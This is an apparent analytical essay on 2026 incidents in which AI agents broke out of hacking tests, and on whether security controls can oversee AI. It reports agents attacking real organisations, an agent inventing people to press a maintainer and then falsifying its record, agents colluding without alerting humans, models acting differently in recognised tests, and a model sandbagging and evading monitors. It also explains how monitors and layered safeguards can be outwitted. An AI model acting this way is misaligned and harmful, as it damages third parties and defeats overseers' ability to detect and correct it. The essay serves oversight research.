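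The 1% limit assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work. Suppose it recognises 80% of the 300 tests and is careful in all of those. Only the other 60 then provide evidence of its behaviour at work, and the limit rises to about 5%. The testers usually do not know how many tests it has recognised.

The trials also have to be independent, because three hundred versions of one scenario with the names changed may amount to only a few separate tests. Testing agents one at a time would have missed much of what happened in July, when agents dropped their objections because other agents told them to.

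A red team can find rare failures that random trials would miss, and researchers can measure how often a known failure happens by running repeated trials. A developer can use both methods by first paying people to look for the worst cases and then running each of those cases many times.

### Agents as genies

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) set out to measure from the security side much of what AI safety researchers call misalignment. They develop Schneier's comparison of AI models to genies. People leave most of what they want unsaid. For example, someone who asks a friend for coffee does not need to tell the friend not to take a stranger's cup.

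They describe two kinds of AI agent as genies. The first misreads the request, like the god Dionysus, who gave King Midas exactly the golden touch he asked for. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the owner's phone number. The second understands the aim but disregards the harm it does to others, like the golem of Jewish legend, which went too far in protecting its community. Asked to buy a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd everyone else out of the queue.

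Both ideas are familiar in AI safety. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed programs that game their goals and programs that cause harmful side effects. Schneier and Raghavan acknowledge that researchers have long studied such behaviour. They exclude simple mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's figures. They also exclude prompt injection because it involves an outsider deceiving the agent, whereas a genie tries to do what its owner asked.

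*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) explains why practitioners should care about how agents fail. Ordinary software usually fails by crashing or freezing, which limits the damage, but an agent can keep acting after something goes wrong. In April 2026, an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups.

The account only partly fits the Hugging Face attack. In July, before the detailed evidence came out, Schneier and Raghavan said the model had taken its goal literally. But an agent that took its instructions literally would have stayed inside its sandbox. The agents behaved more like golems, although a golem would not have falsified the record of its actions. AI safety researchers also use "misalignment" for such falsification, and for a model that behaves well only during testing.

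The proposed Genie coefficient takes its name from the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality of income. It would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. The Gini coefficient has an exact formula, and the Genie coefficient does not have one yet. Schneier and Raghavan describe instead what a good test would contain:

- Each task offers a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks cannot be done honestly at all.
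- The agent works in a sealed copy of a real system, with real tools that it could misuse.
- Testers run the same model in several harnesses, to learn which limits keep it in line.
- Coding, law, medicine and finance each have their own tests.
- The score reflects the agent's worst behaviour, weighs each failure by the harm it would cause, and takes account of whether the agent did the job.

Whether a test counts failures or adds up the harm they cause can change which agent scores worse. Suppose one agent takes 20 forbidden shortcuts that cost £10 each, and another takes a single one that costs £50,000. The first agent is 20 times worse by number of failures, but the second is 250 times worse by total harm. An agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on both measures, unless the score also included usefulness.

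A score based on worst behaviour would need a fixed number of runs. An agent that does something terrible in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of being caught in ten runs and a 95% chance in 300, so a developer could improve its agent's score by testing less. People would also have to judge what a reasonable person would have understood, and they will sometimes disagree. AI judges would be cheaper but would introduce errors that the models share.

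EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that the proposal is less new than it sounds, because people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. ImpossibleBench already does some of this for programming. Schneier and Raghavan reply that existing tests cover scattered pieces and that nobody has combined them for agents in everyday use, which seems fair.

Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter on Schneier's blog, raised the harder objection when he doubted that anyone would keep such a test sealed off. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they had powerful tools, tasks with no honest solution and a strong temptation to cheat. A Genie test of a capable agent would therefore need better containment than OpenAI had, or tools that could do little harm if the agent got out.

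Schneier and Raghavan hope that companies will compete for good scores. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A company that trained its agents on the published tasks could teach them to recognise those tasks. An independent party would have to keep part of the test secret and replace it regularly.

### Outside investigations

After a break-in, a company usually hires a forensic firm to study the logs, work out how the intruder got in and report back. The public often sees only a summary. The investigation of OpenAI's agents was more open, but OpenAI still set limits on it.

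On 29 July 2026, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions for their inquiry. Six resembled questions that METR had suggested for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The inquiry was meant to take two days at OpenAI's offices. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the investigators would have seen less than a quarter of those transcripts.

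The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks a full investigation requires. At OpenAI the investigators had some of it:

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
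| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | None, for the same reason |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also meant that nobody could test whether the model would do the same or something worse in a similar situation.

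The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. They say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring about these particular investigators, but anyone who depends on companies for future invitations will face similar pressure.

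In a letter of 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and requested a list of every similar incident. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing their incidents but objected that the companies still judged their own failures and decided what the public should know. Two experts quoted in Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. They compare this to plane crash investigations, though they grant that the Hugging Face attack was much less severe than a crash.

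In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can demand evidence and is separate from the agency that regulates airlines. Manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to examine and writes the conclusions. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to be frank. An AI inquiry on this model could still use OpenAI's researchers and computers, but OpenAI could no longer choose the dates and questions.

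Cybersecurity has tried a weaker form of independent investigation. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 but gave it no power to compel evidence. With Microsoft's cooperation, the board produced a severe report in 2024 on how Chinese hackers broke into the company's email service. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were studying break-ins at American phone companies. Practitioners who want AI companies to face independent investigators are therefore asking for something their own field mostly lacks.

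Most security investigators looking for a root cause ask which flaw let the intruder in. METR also asks which training runs encouraged the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause. OpenAI has traced some of the behaviour to training, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check that explanation.

Anthropic has since offered broader terms. On 15 October 2026 it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish on incidents as well as risks without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe what Anthropic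 removed and say whether it agrees with the removals.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows why those terms matter. It concerns how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not an incident, and the work began before the new arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

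Security researchers hold back details for a similar reason, but they normally publish them once a patch is out. Anthropic has given no comparable date. It compares its new arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks. Those inspectors have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

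## Whether security practice works for overseeing advanced AI

METR's staff can inspect Anthropic's models, but they cannot watch everything the models do. AI companies handle day-to-day supervision themselves, and most of their methods come from computer security, where practitioners developed them to supervise people and ordinary programs. An AI agent resembles an insider in some ways, but it may become better than its supervisors at the work they are meant to check.

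### Two more accidents in testing

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, going back to April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

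The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company and got login details and access to a customer-facing system's database. It recognised each time that the target was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped program to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. Mythos had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
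- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic, which is judging its own product, considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, though it concedes that Mythos fell short of ideal behaviour. Its reading fits the third model well but Opus poorly, because Opus had noticed the mistake.

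The second accident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test on seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

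Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. By the institute's figures, it misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The institute also can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

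### Missing precautions

| Case | Known practice that was missing | What could still go wrong with it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Checking that the test machines were offline, and reading the logs | A model recognises a real target and continues |
| AISI | Limiting which sites agents could reach, and watching the runs live | An agent deceives people through a connection it needs |
| OpenAI | Separate credentials, and stopping the run after the June alarm | Agents find unknown flaws in software they may use |

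The missing precautions explain most of what went wrong. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and Anthropic says validating the connections beforehand would have helped.

All three organisations study dangerous AI for a living, and they made these mistakes within months of each other, so carelessness may not be the whole explanation. A safeguard that experts often leave out protects people less than its design suggests. The incidents also provide little evidence of how well the missing precautions would have worked, which depends on what each practice requires of the party being supervised.

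### Least privilege

Least privilege works if the supervisor can say in advance what a task requires, and if each permission allows only what the supervisor thinks it allows. This is easy for a receptionist who needs the appointment book, but harder for an agent with an open-ended task. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and the institute gave them access to the whole internet.

Bird says in *Control Collapse*, a paper from an AI security vendor, that least privilege relied on an accountable person behind every credential, and that an AI agent has no such person behind it. This is an overstatement, because practitioners have long given narrow permissions to programs such as backup scripts. A more common problem may be that companies do not apply least privilege. According to longform.social, a study of eleven real attacks on AI agents found that most involved a violation of it.

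A more capable system could use a permission in ways its owner had not imagined. OpenAI's package server was meant to supply software, but the agents used it as a message board. In *Control Failure*, Blaine Dillingham of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a system with almost any goal will tend to seek more access, because access helps it reach that goal. Dillingham also says that OpenAI's simplest safeguard, denying the model internet access, failed. However, OpenAI had left a narrow route through the package server, so the incident tested a restricted connection rather than the absence of one.

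Removing a connection is safer than restricting it, because nobody has to guess what a clever system might do with the remaining access. But an agent with no connections cannot do much of the work that companies want from agents, and people will still read its output and act on it.

### Separation of duties

Under separation of duties, the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve the payment, so a fraud needs two people. Each has to worry that the other will refuse or report it. The safeguard depends on the two people having different interests, or at least fearing different things.

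Copies of an AI model may have neither. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Daniel Kokotajlo says he had expected OpenAI's agents to be more selfish and willing to "snitch on other agents", but none of them alerted a human. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI. At AISI, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. If a company has one copy of a model write code and another approve it, the review may be no more independent than an employee approving their own work. A model from another developer is a better reviewer, although leading models share many errors.

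A human approver stopped the worst of AISI's cases. The agent had attacked a weak point in the approval process, which is that the people running a software project cannot easily tell whether different accounts belong to different people. AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Approval also requires the approver to understand the work. A programmer can read a fifty-line change but may be unable to judge a chip design from a system that designs chips better than any human. Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, however clever the program's author was. But this requires someone to specify exactly what the program must do, and nobody can write such a specification for sound advice to a finance minister.

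### Logging and monitoring

A log is useful if the party being supervised cannot alter it and somebody reads it. Anthropic had records of the April break-in but did not discover it until July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm when an agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. By then the agents had been misbehaving for three days, and nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

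People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so companies use software to pick out suspicious actions, which is difficult. Axelsson (2000) showed in *Base-Rate Fallacy* that intrusion detection software can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because intrusions are so rare.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

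- Real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,990 = about 10,000 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 10,009 = 0.095%, or about one in a thousand

If a person needs five minutes to check an alarm, the company has to employ about 104 people to check alarms full time. Each would see a real alarm about once every eleven working days. Someone who has dismissed a thousand alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next one quickly. Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting a detector even if only half its alarms were false.

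Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes this. Even if the monitor caught all ten, only one alarm in a thousand would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is how well it suppresses false alarms.

Companies can put a second program between the monitor and the staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page a person. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the second program passed on 95% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, staff would receive about 109 alarms a day, nine of them real, which is slightly more than one person's work.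 But if the two programs shared a weakness and the second dismissed only 80% of the false alarms, staff would receive about 2,000 a day, and one in 220 would be real.

This arithmetic understates the chance of catching a long attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions, and a single alarm could have been enough to stop them if someone had acted on it. But the arithmetic overstates the chance of catching an agent that understands the monitor, because the 95% figure is an average over known examples. An agent that could predict what the monitor would flag could keep to the kinds of action the monitor misses.

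Some monitors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever differs from it. In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) warns that an attacker may be able to teach such a system that illegitimate activity is normal. Agents are also harder to monitor this way because their normal activity can change whenever the company installs a new model.

### Reading a model's reasoning

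A monitor can read a model's chain of thought, which gives AI companies one advantage over an employer watching for a dishonest clerk. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing.

The advantage may be shrinking. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline from GPT-5.6 Sol appears across most lengths of output. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

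OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. Because the testers had asked for the evasion, these results mostly show what Astra can do, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

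OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a less monitorable model could also receive fewer flags because the monitor misses more. Suppose Sol misbehaves 1,000 times and the monitor catches 80%, which gives 800 flags. If Astra receives 400 flags, it misbehaved 500 times if the monitor still catches 80%, but 1,000 times, as often as Sol, if the monitor now catches only 40%. OpenAI reports improvements on other alignment tests too, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

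The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their computation without producing text that people can read. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

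People supervising a system more capable than themselves would have to decide whether its written reasoning, or chain of thought, was honest. OpenAI wants ways to audit alignment without relying on that reasoning, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's classifiers already examine models' internal state. If these methods do not improve quickly enough, supervisors will have to judge an agent by what it does.

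### Defence in depth

Several safeguards are better than one if they do not fail together. AISI benefited from very different kinds of safeguards, including a network alarm, a sceptical maintainer, and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in a sandbox.

Anthropic's case was more mixed. PyPI's security systems removed the booby-trapped program after about an hour. By then a security company's scanner, itself a safeguard, had run it, apparently because the scanner treated PyPI programs as safe to install. This gave Mythos a way in, and it used credentials stolen from the company to get further into the company's systems.

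AI companies often add layers of protection of the same kind, with one model watching another. According to the study described on longform.social, "merely stacking ML models" is not true defence in depth. Models share errors, which supports this objection.

Independent layers also have a weakness, because a system's improvements against each layer multiply. A system that gets past each of four independent safeguards 10% of the time would get past all four 0.01% of the time. If a more capable successor gets past each one half the time, it would get past all four 6.25% of the time, which is 625 times as often. This does not apply to layers that work without outwitting the system, such as keeping its network cable unplugged.

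### Planning for a breach

A breach plan works if someone notices the breach, can still shut the intruder out and can repair the damage. Of the five practices, this one seems to suit today's agents best. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm and worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began its review. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

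The victims had less chance to respond. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the break-ins, and was still trying to contact the third.

A plan can also cover a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sessions. It then let some staff use the model again.

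Shutting out an AI system differs from shutting out a burglar because the company will probably build another system. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model and put it away. Kokotajlo told NPR that this sounded like a statement from Jurassic Park that staff had shot the raptor responsible. The next model may behave the same way if the training stays the same, so a breach plan for AI has to include changes to training.

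If a system is more capable than its overseers, the plan could fail at the first step because nobody notices anything wrong, or at the last step if the damage is irreversible.

### The case for familiar safeguards

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that practices like these, properly used, can keep AI under control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Their argument about control has four steps:

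1. A capable system is dangerous only if it gains power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings.
2. In most work that matters, AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI. Chess is an exception, because speed counts for so much.
3. Organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable on less important ones.
4. People can therefore use familiar safeguards to stop AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

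Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that fall between relying on alignment alone and having a person approve every action. These include audits, monitoring that alerts a person when necessary, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit. They also want people to be able to reverse what a system does. They expect that a person who had to approve every action would end up approving actions without checking them, or that the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

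They would put most defences outside the model, since it often lacks the context to recognise a harmful request. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. They call deception by a model "a mere engineering problem" and say defenders can study the model's internals and use AI to look for lies.

Some of what happened in 2026 fits this account. AISI's worst case ended when someone outside the test treated a stranger's code with normal caution. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned, and the companies did roughly that.

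The third step looks weaker. The agents had not earned anyone's trust with less important work. Their developers and testers had turned off safeguards because they were still finding out what the agents could do. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, but all three accidents happened in testing. For this reason, Dillingham wants continuous expert oversight inside AI companies. He considers the twice-yearly audits in a draft House bill far too infrequent.

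Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. But a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence broke into another company.

Their broader policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harms that nobody predicted. It is useful whatever the source of the harm. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defends resilience as an alternative to measures such as restricting which models companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

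They differ most from AI safety researchers on the second step. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide the work does not cover "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. They say they do not know what will follow the world they describe. If systems do become much more capable than people with AI tools, their essay offers little reason to expect the safeguards to hold.

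### Guards who fall behind

Many AI safety researchers want companies to use these safeguards but expect the safeguards to stop working eventually. Each one depends at some step on a person who can foresee, understand or notice what the system does, which will become harder as systems improve.

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped establish AI control as a field, argued in 2024 that developers could probably control the first very useful models even if those models were working against them, but that this control would not last once systems became far more capable than people. On this view, security gives researchers more time, and the value of that time depends on whether they use it to solve alignment.

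Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the guards will improve too, because they will use AI themselves and can look inside the system they are guarding. Whether this works depends largely on whether the guards' AI is independent of the system it monitors. Astra's lower monitorability also suggests that guards may be less able to see inside models as the models become more capable.

Another reply is that a guard does not always have to be cleverer than the prisoner. A prison officer can keep a chess champion locked up without knowing how to play chess. But the comparison holds better when nobody wants anything from the prisoner, whereas an AI company runs its system to get code, designs and advice that it plans to use.

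Nobody knows at what level of capability the safeguards would fail. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report predates the summer's accidents, which add evidence about what agents attempt but do not show when people would fail to stop them.

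### What controls leave alone

Insider-style controls limit what a model can do without changing what it is trying to do. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

A practitioner could reply that banks control their clerks without reforming their characters, but those controls have to catch only a few people because most clerks are honest. In the monitoring example, if 10,000 of the million daily actions were harmful instead of ten, about half the alarms would be real, which would make the reviewers' job less tedious. But the monitor would also miss 500 harmful actions a day instead of one every two days. Alignment reduces the number of harmful actions that the monitor has to catch.

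In the summer's accidents, the agents mostly seem to have been trying to finish their tasks. Schneier (2026) classes AISI's case as "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. If they are right, some remedies are simple, because AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving real people, and in a number of runs faulty instructions had led the agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed.

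Better instructions will not be enough, though. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, and many of OpenAI's agents had identified attacking Hugging Face as outside their task. Training may do more. Of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped when it identified its target as real, although Anthropic rightly warns that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

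### Safety cases

A company that relies on both alignment and controls needs a way to decide whether the two together are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use them. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

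For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer would break this into smaller claims that each need their own evidence, for example that the agents cannot reach the internet, that staff would notice within ten minutes if they did, and that staff could then stop them.

This would probably have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's tests. Somebody would have had to show that the machines were offline, and trying to load a web page on one would have revealed that they were not. AISI would have had to justify giving hacking agents access to the open internet. It admits it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

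OpenAI has moved towards asking for evidence before it trains a model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack and early signs of Astra's hacking ability had made stronger safeguards more urgent at every stage of training. The company said its largest planned run would wait for "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In a September policy statement, OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing any system it could not sufficiently safeguard.

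A safety case would go further by stating in advance what evidence is enough to start a run, so that a reviewer could disagree before it starts. The reviewer also needs some independence from the company, which can usually find an argument for a run it wants to start.

Claims about the model itself are the hardest to support. A developer can argue that a model is unable to get past the safeguards, but this becomes less convincing as models grow more capable and better at hacking. The developer can instead argue that the model would not try, but the evidence for that comes largely from tests the model may recognise and from reasoning it may have learned to control. OpenAI's findings about Astra make this argument harder to support too.
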